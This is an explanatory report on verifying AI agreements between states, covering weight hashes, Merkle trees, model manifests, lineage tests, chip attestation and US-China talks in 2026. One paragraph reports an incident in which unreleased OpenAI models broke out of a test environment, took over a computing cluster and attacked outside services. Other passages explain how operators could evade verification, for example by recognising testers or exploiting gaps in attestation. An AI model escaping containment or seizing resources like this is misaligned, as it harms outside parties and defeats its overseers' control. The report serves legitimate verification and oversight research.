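# Verifying which AI model is running and verifying how it behaves: what each can prove in an international agreement

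## What does an AI agreement need to verify?

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need verification, as nuclear treaties did, because few governments will hold back a valuable technology on a rival's word alone. It is less obvious what inspectors would examine than it is with warheads, because an AI model is a file. Its owner can copy it, alter it slightly or run a different one in its place without any change visible from outside the data center.

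A party to an agreement might have to prove that the model running on certain chips is a specific model that has passed certain evaluations. This example comes from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds equipment for such checks. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as how much it helps someone who wants to make a pathogen.

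That claim contains two separate claims. The first is an identity claim, that the chips are running this model and no other. An inspector checks it by comparing the model in the data centre with the one on record. The second is a behaviour claim, that the model has or lacks some capability, tendency or safeguard. Comparison can't verify this, so somebody has to test the model.

### One model, two states

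Suppose State A tells State B that it has trained a model, M. Examiners that both states accept test M and find that it gives no useful help with biological weapons. State A then promises to serve only M. Serving a model means running it to answer requests, whether from the public or from the developer's own researchers.

Here, State A is the Prover, which must show that it complies. State B, or an agency acting for it, is the Verifier, which checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that the Prover may be a government answering for private companies on its territory, so the party that makes the promise may not run the chips itself.

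An agreement that names M has to define what M includes. It could mean only the weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the model's code, determine its outputs. But users outside the laboratory deal with a deployed system, which combines the weights with the code, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), any adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify the main ones), the sampling settings that govern how the system picks each word, and any surrounding filters and tools. The difference matters to State B. If the examiners tested M behind a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, their result applies only to M with that filter. State A could later remove the filter, and the weights would still match the record even though the test result no longer applied.

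Even a careful definition leaves a hole. State B may satisfy itself that the chips in a given hall run M, and that M is harmless in the agreed sense, and know nothing about a second hall three hundred kilometres away. The promise was to serve *only* M, so State B also needs a completeness claim: that no relevant computing or model has gone undeclared. Put together, the argument that State A keeps its promise has three premises:

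1. All of State A's serving takes place in the work it has declared (completeness).
2. That declared work runs M (identity).
3. M gives no useful help with biological weapons (behaviour).

Together, these premises imply that no model State A serves gives such help. Without the behaviour claim, State B knows exactly which model is running but not whether it is dangerous. Without the identity claim, the examiners' report may describe a model that State A isn't running. Without the completeness claim, what State B has learned applies only to the places it was shown.

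Completeness also needs a different kind of evidence from the other two. Identity and behaviour concern what State A puts forward for inspection, and an honest State A has every reason to make that inspection go smoothly. Completeness concerns anything State A has left out, so inspecting declared sites cannot establish it for the rest of the country or for chips that State A's companies rent abroad.

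Baker and colleagues see several problems with State B relying only on opening an account with State A's AI service and asking it questions. State B would learn nothing about deployments that are not public, which could include disinformation operations, cyberattacks or unsafe research inside the developer. A dishonest operator might also recognise the tester from the prompts or the network address and answer from a different model, although Baker and colleagues grant that recognising tests may be difficult. Testing from outside also doesn't show how a model came to behave as it does. If a model is easy to misuse, State B may want to know whether its safeguards were never good enough or whether someone trained them away.

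### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, so that if every claim in it is true, the Prover cannot have used large-scale AI computing in breach of the rules. Their version has four subgoals. The two numbered 1 cover declared work, which the Prover has itself reported, and the two numbered 2 cover everything else.

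| Subgoal | What the Verifier must establish | In the example | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared models and their outputs came about in the way the Prover says | The answers leaving the declared cluster come from M | Identity |
| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | M gives no useful help with biological weapons | Behaviour |
| 2A | Declared work accounts for all the use of known data centres | The declared cluster does not also run a second model | Completeness |
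| 2B | The Prover has no hidden data centres and no large scattered collections of chips that it could use for violations | State A has no other cluster | Completeness |

The last column is a slightly rough fit. Subgoal 1A includes training, so it covers how M was produced as well as whether M is the model answering. Another of Amodo's example claims, that training is proceeding according to agreed code and data, belongs there. Subgoal 1B covers more than behaviour. A rule might cap the computation that goes into a model or forbid certain weapons data in training, and a Verifier could check either one without querying the model.

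Some rules hardly involve a particular model. For example, Amodo also lists the claim that a set of chips is doing only inference (running finished models) and no training. A Verifier could in principle confirm that without learning which model is running or what it can do. Baker and colleagues consider a hypothetical agreement in which a state shares access to a specific model with other countries. The recipients would want an identity check for their own benefit, because they would fear getting a worse model than the one they were promised. If the state promises to share its *best* model, an identity check is not enough, because the recipients must also know that the developer has nothing better in reserve.

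The split into subgoals has a practical use. A Prover who intends to cheat, and who wants to avoid being caught, will cheat wherever the chance of detection is lowest. Baker and colleagues conclude that the detection probability of the whole regime equals that of its weakest subgoal:

P(detection) = min(p₁A, p₁B, p₂A, p₂B)

In an invented example, the Verifier would catch a false statement about which model is running 95% of the time, a rigged evaluation 80% of the time, a second job on declared chips 90% of the time and a hidden cluster 30% of the time. If State A cheats, it will build the hidden cluster because that is the least likely to be caught, so the regime as a whole catches it 30% of the time. Raising the detection rate for false statements about the model from 95% to 99.9% would not change that. According to the paper, the formula does not capture a Prover that spreads small violations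 over several subgoals, for instance by combining a little unexplained computing at declared sites with a little at undeclared ones.

What does help is a second method aimed at the *same* subgoal. If State B has two independent ways to find a hidden cluster, each with a 30% chance, then both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and detection rises to 51%. This is the thinking behind the six "layers" that Baker and colleagues propose, each containing a mechanism for every subgoal:

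- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which are devices that copy or digest the data passing through a cable
- analog sensors that record such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The paper calls the layers "largely independent", but the multiplication above assumes they are fully independent. An insider who can mislead interviewers may also be able to tamper with a sensor, and the multiplication would then overstate the gain.

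Baker and colleagues deal only with large-scale computing, which they define as what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over multiple months. Many verification methods rely on random sampling and approximation, so they cannot distinguish a small enough violation from statistical noise. Checking small users would also intrude on ordinary computer owners. In practice, then, State A's promise to "serve only M" means that it serves nothing else at scale. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a risk, because a frontier model may not need a large deployment to be dangerous. They think chip features and network taps might eventually cover small deployments as well, since those methods could track every copy of a model's weights. They do not expect that of sensors, whose margins of error would hide a small deployment, or of whistleblowers and interviews, since a small deployment needs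 few people.

They also distinguish verifying compliance with a rule from judging whether the rule is a good one. State B might confirm beyond doubt that M scores below some threshold on an agreed test, but the threshold could be in the wrong place or the test could measure the wrong thing. They treat writing technical rules that achieve what the negotiators wanted as a separate, unsolved problem.

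### Why State A will not simply hand over the model

State A could settle an identity claim most directly by giving State B the weights to inspect, but it will refuse. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model, so disclosing them to a rival for inspection also transfers the technology irreversibly. Baker and colleagues observe that avoiding such leaks has been politically crucial to international verification in the past, mainly because leaks can create serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, because they reveal trade secrets. AI developers have many secrets of both kinds in their weights, algorithms, training data and user data.

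The Verifier also has secrets to protect. Amodo's list of things that a verification scheme should withhold includes the evaluation sets, which are the questions used in the tests. A Prover who has read the questions can train a model to pass them, and a good set of questions about biological weapons shouldn't be shared widely anyway. A test needs both State A's model and State B's questions, but neither state wants the other to see what it holds. Amodo proposes "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else closed.

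Even if State A published M's weights for anyone to download and test without limit, State B would still not know whether State A's chips were running M.

Mutual distrust makes the problem harder. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) describes how Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington takes little reassurance from a safety pledge that no outsider can check, however sincere. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is hardly neutral, and much of the essay complains that American safety vocabulary doubles as industrial policy. But the complaint matters for claims about behaviour, because a test result persuades a rival only if the rival accepts the test, and a rival may suspect that a test designed by the other side alone is biased.

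Dong thinks countries can start verifying AI before they trust each other, as the Cold War superpowers did when they began seismic monitoring and on-site inspection. The essay describes systems that keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. It asserts that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights.

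That last assertion is true of the mathematics but too optimistic about the engineering. Baker and colleagues examined the mechanisms one at a time and found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they also report that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. They expect that, until that work makes substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the methods that rely on chips, taps and sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their results would be less certain. Practical work is still at the scale of single racks. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that will rerun samples of declared work and compare the results. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of Nvidia H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and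 publishes its findings, including failures.

A regime intrusive enough to satisfy State B could also expose sensitive information, hold back innovation or concentrate power in whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues therefore want limits built in from the start, such as restricting the checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve before anyone uses verification equipment to shut chips down.

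### What governments had agreed by early December 2026

By then, the United States and China had announced nothing that committed either of them to verify anything about an AI model. But they had moved closer to the subject than before, and pressure had come from inside the industry.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their concern is AI that does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, judged the word "pacing" too vague to act on and proposed a conditional version. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds. If a developer crossed one, incentives would push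 it to shift chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI. To check compliance, a Verifier would have to know what the chips were being used for, which falls mainly under subgoals 1A and 2A.

IFP also describes an incident from the same month in which several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The incident shows why verifiers need to look beyond the public product, since no customer could have found those models by questioning the ones on sale.

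Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), and an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs. The summit produced a standing dialogue, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports both.

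*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which nearly match. The White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither passage mentions inspection or verification. The incident channel is worth having, but it carries only what the sender chooses to send, so if State A's model misbehaves and State A stays silent, State B cannot find out through it.

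The plans for November came somewhat closer to addressing claims about how models behave. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would partly address Dong's complaint about one-sided tests, but they would not give either country access to the other's models. The same article notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

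Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise from that interview. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and the other is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A Verifier would need to know which version applies, since the first would cover many small decisions that the second leaves out.

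The Chinese account also differs. In the state news agency's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. The report doesn't mention military use or the November round of the dialogue. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even with an agreed text, the understanding would be difficult to check by the means described so far, because it concerns who makes a decision. A Verifier could know exactly which model an army uses and how it scores on every test without learning who makes the decision.

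The closest thing to a joint answer is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, American and Chinese among them, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It discusses how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims" and describes three complementary ways to check them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and more research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry are needed before anyone can say which arrangements both countries would accept. The paper binds no government. IFP recommends that Washington use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures with Beijing. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

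## What does a hash of a model's weights prove?

State B wants to verify that the model in State A's data centre is M, but State A won't show it the weights. A cryptographic hash partly solves this problem. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file of any length. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper on arms control for military AI, gives an example in which SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters.

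The same file always gives the same hash, and the calculation is quick. In practice, nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash or find two files that share a hash. Even a small change to the file produces a completely different hash. Under SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a hash that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3.

Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors who have examined a weapon's software should hash it and keep the hash. At the next inspection they hash the software again. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the software. The stored hash reveals nothing about the code.

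### Committing to a model

A published hash also works as a commitment, which fixes what a party can later disclose without disclosing it now. For M, the steps would be:

1. State A hashes M's weight files and publishes the hash.
2. The examiners hash the files they test and quote that hash in their report.
3. Later, perhaps in a dispute, State A shows a file to an inspector whom both states accept.
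4. The inspector hashes the file. If the result matches, this is the file State A committed to and the examiners tested.

State A cannot swap in a different file at step 3, because it would need a second file with the same hash.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies cryptographic commitments to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea. The state commits at the outset to a complete list of its sites and assets, then reveals the entries in stages as diplomacy advances. The scheme also requires inspections to check that the list is correct and complete, because a state can commit to an incomplete list just as easily. A list of AI models would need inspections for the same reason.

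Nobody can guess billions of weights, but State B might find a short text, such as a system prompt, by hashing guesses until one matched. State A can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. State A later reveals the salt along with the text.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Mittelsteadt noted in 2021 that even functions backed by the US standards institute have had serious flaws, but considered a break of the best functions available then immensely improbable. Because a treaty may have to last for decades, the parties could record two hashes from unrelated functions, so that one still works if the other is broken.

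### Checking one piece of a very large model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. With a single hash of the whole, State A would have to produce all two terabytes for every check. A Merkle tree, which is a hierarchy of hashes, lets an inspector check one piece. State A cuts the weights into pieces called shards, here eight of them:

```
                  root
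           /                \
       H1234                H5678
      /     \              /     \
    H12     H34          H56     H78
   /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
  h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

State A hashes each shard to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. State A publishes only the root.

Suppose the inspector asks for shard 3. State A hands over the shard and the hashes h4, H12 and H5678. The inspector hashes the shard to get h3, combines it with h4 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H5678. If the result equals the published root, shard 3 is the one State A committed to. The inspector does not see the other seven shards. Doubling the number of shards adds only one hash to the check, so a model in 1,024 shards needs ten.

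The inspector should pick shards at random after State A has published the root. If a tenth of the shards differ from the originals, 44 random picks will include at least one altered shard 99% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). If only one of 1,024 shards differs, 44 picks will find it about 4% of the time. A machine that both sides trust has to hash every shard to rule out a change that small.

Industry practice is simpler than a hash tree. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, lists every file with its hash and puts one digital signature over the whole list. For a model stored in a few hundred files, this works nearly as well as a tree. The extra complexity of a tree becomes worthwhile when there are millions of pieces.

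### What the hash leaves out

A hash contains no information about what a model does. The hash of a harmless model and the hash of a dangerous one look equally random. State B can learn something about M's behaviour from its hash only because the examiners' report quotes that hash.

A hash identifies a file, but users interact with a running service. State A could keep model M on a disk, let inspectors hash it every morning, and run a different model on the chips that serve users. If State A's own software computes the hash, it could report the expected value regardless of what the chips had loaded. The hashed file and the running model can also differ without bad faith because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a model is often not the team that deploys it.

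*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes closing the gap by comparing hashes of the weights and code at training, evaluation and deployment. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would compute each hash, and the chip would sign it. A TEE is a part of a processor designed to run known code on data that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Scher and Thiergart add that anyone can compare hashes without such hardware, but the comparison is unlikely to be secure. So State B has to trust whatever computed the hash and loaded the file.

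### What counts as the same model?

Suppose State A rounds M's weights from 16 bits to 8 so that M fits on fewer chips. Users would hardly notice, but the hash would be completely different from the one on record. If State A instead removed the pathogen filter, the hash would still match, but the service would be more dangerous.

| State A's change | Hash of the weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
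| Alters one weight slightly | Unrelated to the old one | Almost always the same |
| Rounds to lower precision | Unrelated | Usually close |
| Fine-tunes (trains M further on new data) | Unrelated | Anything from barely changed to very different |
| Rewrites the system prompt | Same | Can change a lot |
| Loads an adapter beside the weights | Same | Can change as much as with fine-tuning |
| Removes a filter | Same | Blocked answers now reach users |
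| Changes the sampling settings | Same | Rare answers become more or less common |
| Adds a tool | Same | The system can do new things, such as run code |

An agreement that refers to "the same model" therefore has to define the term. Defining it as a match on the weight hash would wrongly exclude the cases in the top half of the table and wrongly include those in the bottom half.

The bottom half is easier to fix, because State A can declare more than the weights. The declaration needs an entry for each stage of handling a request, since a change at any stage can change what the user receives. First, the user's text passes through an input filter. The system adds its standing instructions, and a tokenizer cuts the text into numbered pieces. The code then runs the weights and any adapters at a particular numerical precision, and the sampling settings govern how each word is chosen. Tools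 may supply outside information, and an output filter checks the answer before it is sent.

The declaration should also name the version that the model came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which belongs to a standard for recording where digital files originate, offers a pattern for this: its manifests can list a source file as an "ingredient" of a later one. A short manifest for M might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

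```
model:           M, version 7        valid from: 15 January 2027
weights:         Merkle root 9f3c...  (1,024 shards)
precision:       8-bit
adapters:        none
tokenizer:       hash c07e...
serving code:    hash 5d12...
system prompt:   salted hash e8a4...
sampling:        temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95
filters:         input, hash 77b0...; output, hash 1c9d...
tools:           web search, read-only; settings hash 60fa...
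parent:          M, version 6, Merkle root b2e6...
change:          fine-tuning, then rounding to 8-bit
signed:          State A
```

Some entries in the manifest can never be exact. State A can specify a search tool's settings but not the web results it will return. If business customers write their own system prompts, State A can declare only its own prompt and the limits it places on theirs. A service that routes requests among several models needs a manifest for each model, plus an entry for the software that chooses between them.

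### Testing whether one model derives from another

According to the manifest above, version 7 came from version 6. An inspector cannot confirm this from the two hashes and has to compare the weights themselves. This can work because fine-tuning and similar methods usually make only limited changes to the original model, as *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) observes.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether one model derives from another. Training starts from random numbers, which set the order of the thousands of units in each layer. The researchers match every unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other. If one model derives from the other, the first unit matches the first, the second matches the second, and so on. If the two models had separate random starts, the matching is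 a random shuffle, and the researchers can calculate exactly how often chance would produce as much order as they see.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 public models of the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of what its ancestor had used. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not flag them as related. The exact probabilities hold only if nobody has reordered the units after training. A second version of the test handles reordering by aligning the units first. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it still reliably separated related from unrelated pairs.

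Their results also show why similar behaviour is poor evidence of descent. CodeLlama derives from Llama 2, yet its next-word predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) subtract the structure that all trained models of a given type share and compare what remains. Their score is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In a benchmark of 45 pairs of small language models, the lowest score for a descendant was 0.855 and the highest for any other model was 0.004. Copies that had been fine-tuned, rounded, pruned (had some weights removed) or merged with an adapter all counted as descendants. Distilled models, which start from random weights and learn to imitate another model's outputs, did not count as descendants and scored about 0.002.

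Among public models, two derivatives of LLaMA-2 scored above 0.99. CodeLlama scored 0.336 after long further training, and seven independent models scored within 0.0005 of zero.

That separation is perfect, but it doesn't establish a low error rate. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score exceeds the highest score of any known independent model. Under some statistical assumptions, using n independent models for comparison guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/(n + 1), or 12.5% with seven models. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take 99 independently trained models of the same architecture, and there may be none for a secret frontier model.

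Methods for detecting whether one model is derived from another vary widely in accuracy. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compared five methods on one benchmark at a 1% false-alarm rate. They caught 37.4%, 63.4%, 94.3%, 99.2% and 100% of the related pairs, and the paper's own method scored the 100%. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) found that REEF, the method that caught 63.4%, often flags independent models as derived. Heavy retraining is also a problem for some methods. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two older weight-based scores fell clearly on some fine-tuned models, while the paper's new score stayed near 1. Negotiators would do better to name a specific test and threshold than to write "derived from" and let inspectors decide what it means.

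Most of these scores are also symmetric, so they cannot show which model came first. If version 7 and version 6 are related, version 7 may descend from version 6, or both may descend from a third model that State A never declared. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction of descent using a third related model. A parent and two fine-tuned children can be treated as the corners of a triangle. The children usually change in unrelated directions, so the angle at the parent is close to 90 degrees. The angles at the children are then smaller, about 45 degrees each if the two changed by equal amounts. Given a parent and its child, the method identifies the model with the wider angle as the parent.

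Li and colleagues tested 176 models in 16 families and got the direction right 95.3% of the time, judged against family trees taken from the models' public descriptions. But State B is worried about the undeclared third model, so it needs to tell a parent and child from two siblings. On that task, the balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair) was 82.4%, which is enough to prompt questions but too low to support an accusation.

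All of these tests need both sets of weights, so the comparison would have to run somewhere both states trust and output only the score. Inferring lineage from a model's answers would not require the weights, but *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes answer-based methods as less reliable.

### Handling routine updates

The examiners tested one system, so their result applies to another without further argument only if the two match on everything in the manifest. But if the agreement accepted only exact matches, State A would be in breach the first time it fixed a bug, and State B could not tell whether State A had fixed a bug or switched to a completely different model. A lineage test can usually distinguish the two.

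A lineage test can't replace the exact match either. If someone fine-tunes M to remove its safeguards, the result is still descended from M and may well score close to 1. A ban on a particular dangerous model needs a lineage test as well as the exact match, because otherwise changing a single weight would take the model outside the ban. Even then, neither check would flag a distilled imitation, and only testing its behaviour could reveal the problem.

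Updates are frequent enough for the rules to matter. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between the version that outside testers see and the one customers get. An agreement could deal with this in several ways:

- **Freeze the system.** Any change to the manifest requires a new evaluation before release. This gives State B the most assurance, but it also delays security fixes.
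- **Approve several versions at once.** The examiners test, say, the 16-bit and 8-bit versions together, and State A may switch between them freely. This suits changes that State A can foresee.
- **Sort changes by type.** A new sampling setting within an agreed range needs only a notice, a new system prompt needs a short test, and new weights or a removed filter need the full evaluation.
- **Cap the total change.** State A may update the weights without asking until they have moved a set distance from the last version that the examiners tested.

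The cap is close to Scher and Thiergart's suggestion of tamper-resistant audit trails that could show one model to be a slightly changed version of another. They caution that securing such a trail means securing all the hardware and software beneath it. A cap also limits only the change in the weights, and a small change there can produce a large change in behaviour, so it would need short behavioural tests alongside it. The distance should be measured from the last tested version, since a series of small permitted changes could otherwise add up to a change of any size.

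Sorting updates by type, with a cap on small weight updates, looks the most workable. Under any of these rules, State A could publish a salted hash of each new manifest before the update goes live. This takes almost no effort and doesn't reveal the manifest's contents, and it gives State B a dated list of versions to choose from for later inspection.

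## Can a chip be trusted to report which model it is running?

State A can publish a manifest for M and still run something else, so State B needs evidence from the chips that process users' requests. Remote attestation is the most direct way to get it. In remote attestation, a machine sends a signed statement of what it has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks it. Businesses already rely on this when they rent computers they don't control. Attestation is much harder between rival states, mainly because one of them owns the building that houses the chips.

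### How remote attestation works

The usual vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The machine that has to prove something is the attester, its signed statement is the evidence, and the approved values for comparison are the reference values. For an AI server, the sequence is roughly this:

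1. Secure boot. The chip starts from code that its maker built in. This code checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, and won't start it if the signature is wrong. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe how a dedicated security processor on Nvidia's H100 makes this check before the main control firmware can run.
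2. Measurement. Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it. The start-up firmware hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the operating system, and the chain can continue up to the program that serves the model. Secure boot keeps out unsigned firmware, but an old version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature. The measurements show State B which version is running.
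3. Challenge. State B sends a long random number, called a nonce, which the reply must contain. Without it, State A could send a genuine report from last month, when the machine really was running M.
4. Signature. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce. In the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the signing key derives from identities embedded in the silicon, including a unique key that Nvidia burns into each chip at manufacture. A chain of certificates lets State B confirm that the signature comes from a real Nvidia chip.
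5. Comparison. State B compares the measurements with the reference values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls these "golden" measurements. Nvidia signs and hosts them, and it also runs a service that reports whether it has revoked a certificate.

An Nvidia GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) can provide this protection only when it works with a CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, that has its own TEE. Intel and AMD both sell such CPUs. Intel describes a set-up in which its own service checks the CPU and Nvidia's independently checks the GPU. State B could run the GPU comparison on its own computers, since Nvidia offers a local version, but the reference values would still come from Nvidia. If State A were the United States, State B would be relying on companies under State A's jurisdiction to say what a correct report looks like.

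### Where the hash of the weights enters

Nvidia describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. That would be true whichever model the chip was running. According to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's question on Nvidia's forum, the GPU report contains measurements of the driver and the start-up firmware. The CPU's report can add the operating system and the serving program, but not the weights, because the server reads those from disk after it has started.

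Tinfoil (2026), in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, describes one solution. Tinfoil is a company that serves AI models from inside TEEs. It puts the root of a Merkle tree, computed over the weights, into something that the CPU does measure:

```
root hash of the weights
      |   written into
settings file
      |   hashed into
start-up line of the operating system
      |   measured by
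CPU at launch
      |   included in
signed attestation
```

This only commits the machine to a set of weights that it hasn't loaded yet. The operating system enforces the commitment by checking each block of the weights against the root whenever the serving program reads it from disk. If the block doesn't match, the read fails. An attestation therefore shows State B the expected root and that the software will load only data that matches it from that disk.

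The method adds little overhead. Tinfoil found that the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the storage a model needs. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but this happens only when the server starts, and the checks don't slow the model afterwards. The method also works for secret weights, because users see only the root.

State A and State B would have to agree on exactly what to hash. Tinfoil, for example, packs the weights into a disk image and builds a hash tree over its four-kilobyte blocks. The root of that tree won't match a root computed over 1,024 shards of the same weights, so M's manifest should record the root computed the same way the servers will compute it.

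What State B learns depends on how much of the system the attestation covers:

| The attestation covers | State B learns that | State A could still change |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware and driver | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | The model and the software that serves it |
| The operating system and serving program as well | Approved code started on the machine | The weights |
| The root hash of the weights as well | The program can load only M from the checked disk | System prompt, adapters, sampling settings and filters |
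| Every entry in the manifest as well | The machine started in the declared state | Anything outside the TEE, such as a filter on another server |

Even the last row depends on what the approved code allows. If the serving program lets an operator load an adapter while it is running, the launch measurements will not reflect the change. Examiners therefore have to read the code and approve only a version that blocks such changes.

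State B also needs to know that a given answer came from the attested machine. The TEE can create a signing key pair when it starts and include the public key in its attestation. If it then signs each answer, State B can match the answer to the attestation. Without these signatures, State A could keep one compliant server to answer the challenges and send users' questions to other machines.

### Confidential computing in late 2026

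Vendors sell TEEs under the name confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as the GPU generations that support it. Until recently, the main technical objection to using it for frontier models was that they need many GPUs at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a survey, still described GPU confidential computing as limited to one chip at a time.

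Newer work has made that out of date. On Hopper machines, a customer can take all the connected GPUs, so nobody else shares the links between them. Blackwell machines encrypt those links. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models across eight B200 chips in protected mode. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs according to VentureBeat. It had entered production by June 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. That month, an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system.

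The attestation of Blackwell machines also has a gap that matters more for a treaty than for a business. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested B300 servers, in which switches carry data between the GPUs. A customer can verify the CPU, the GPUs and the apparent health of the connections, but not the software that controls the switches or the routing tables that determine where the data may go. The machine's host runs that software, and under an agreement the host would be State A or one of its companies, the party that State B is checking. Yin and Wang suggest moving the control software into a separate TEE and signing the routing tables.

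Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Yin and Wang found that a B300 does its core arithmetic at 99.8% of normal speed in protected mode. The delay comes from traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which the machine has to encrypt, so software that sends many small instructions is delayed by each one. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, a step took 2.41 times as long in protected mode when the CPU sent about 181 instructions separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the GPU replayed them as one recorded batch.

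*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The think tank examined GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) on eight H200 chips. Most of the overhead arose because the examiners' tools forced the model to run one instruction at a time.

| Work in protected mode | Chips | Slowdown | Source |
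|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, well configured | B200 | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving, standard software | B200 | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving, before fixes | B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Ordinary serving | Nvidia GPUs | 5–7% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
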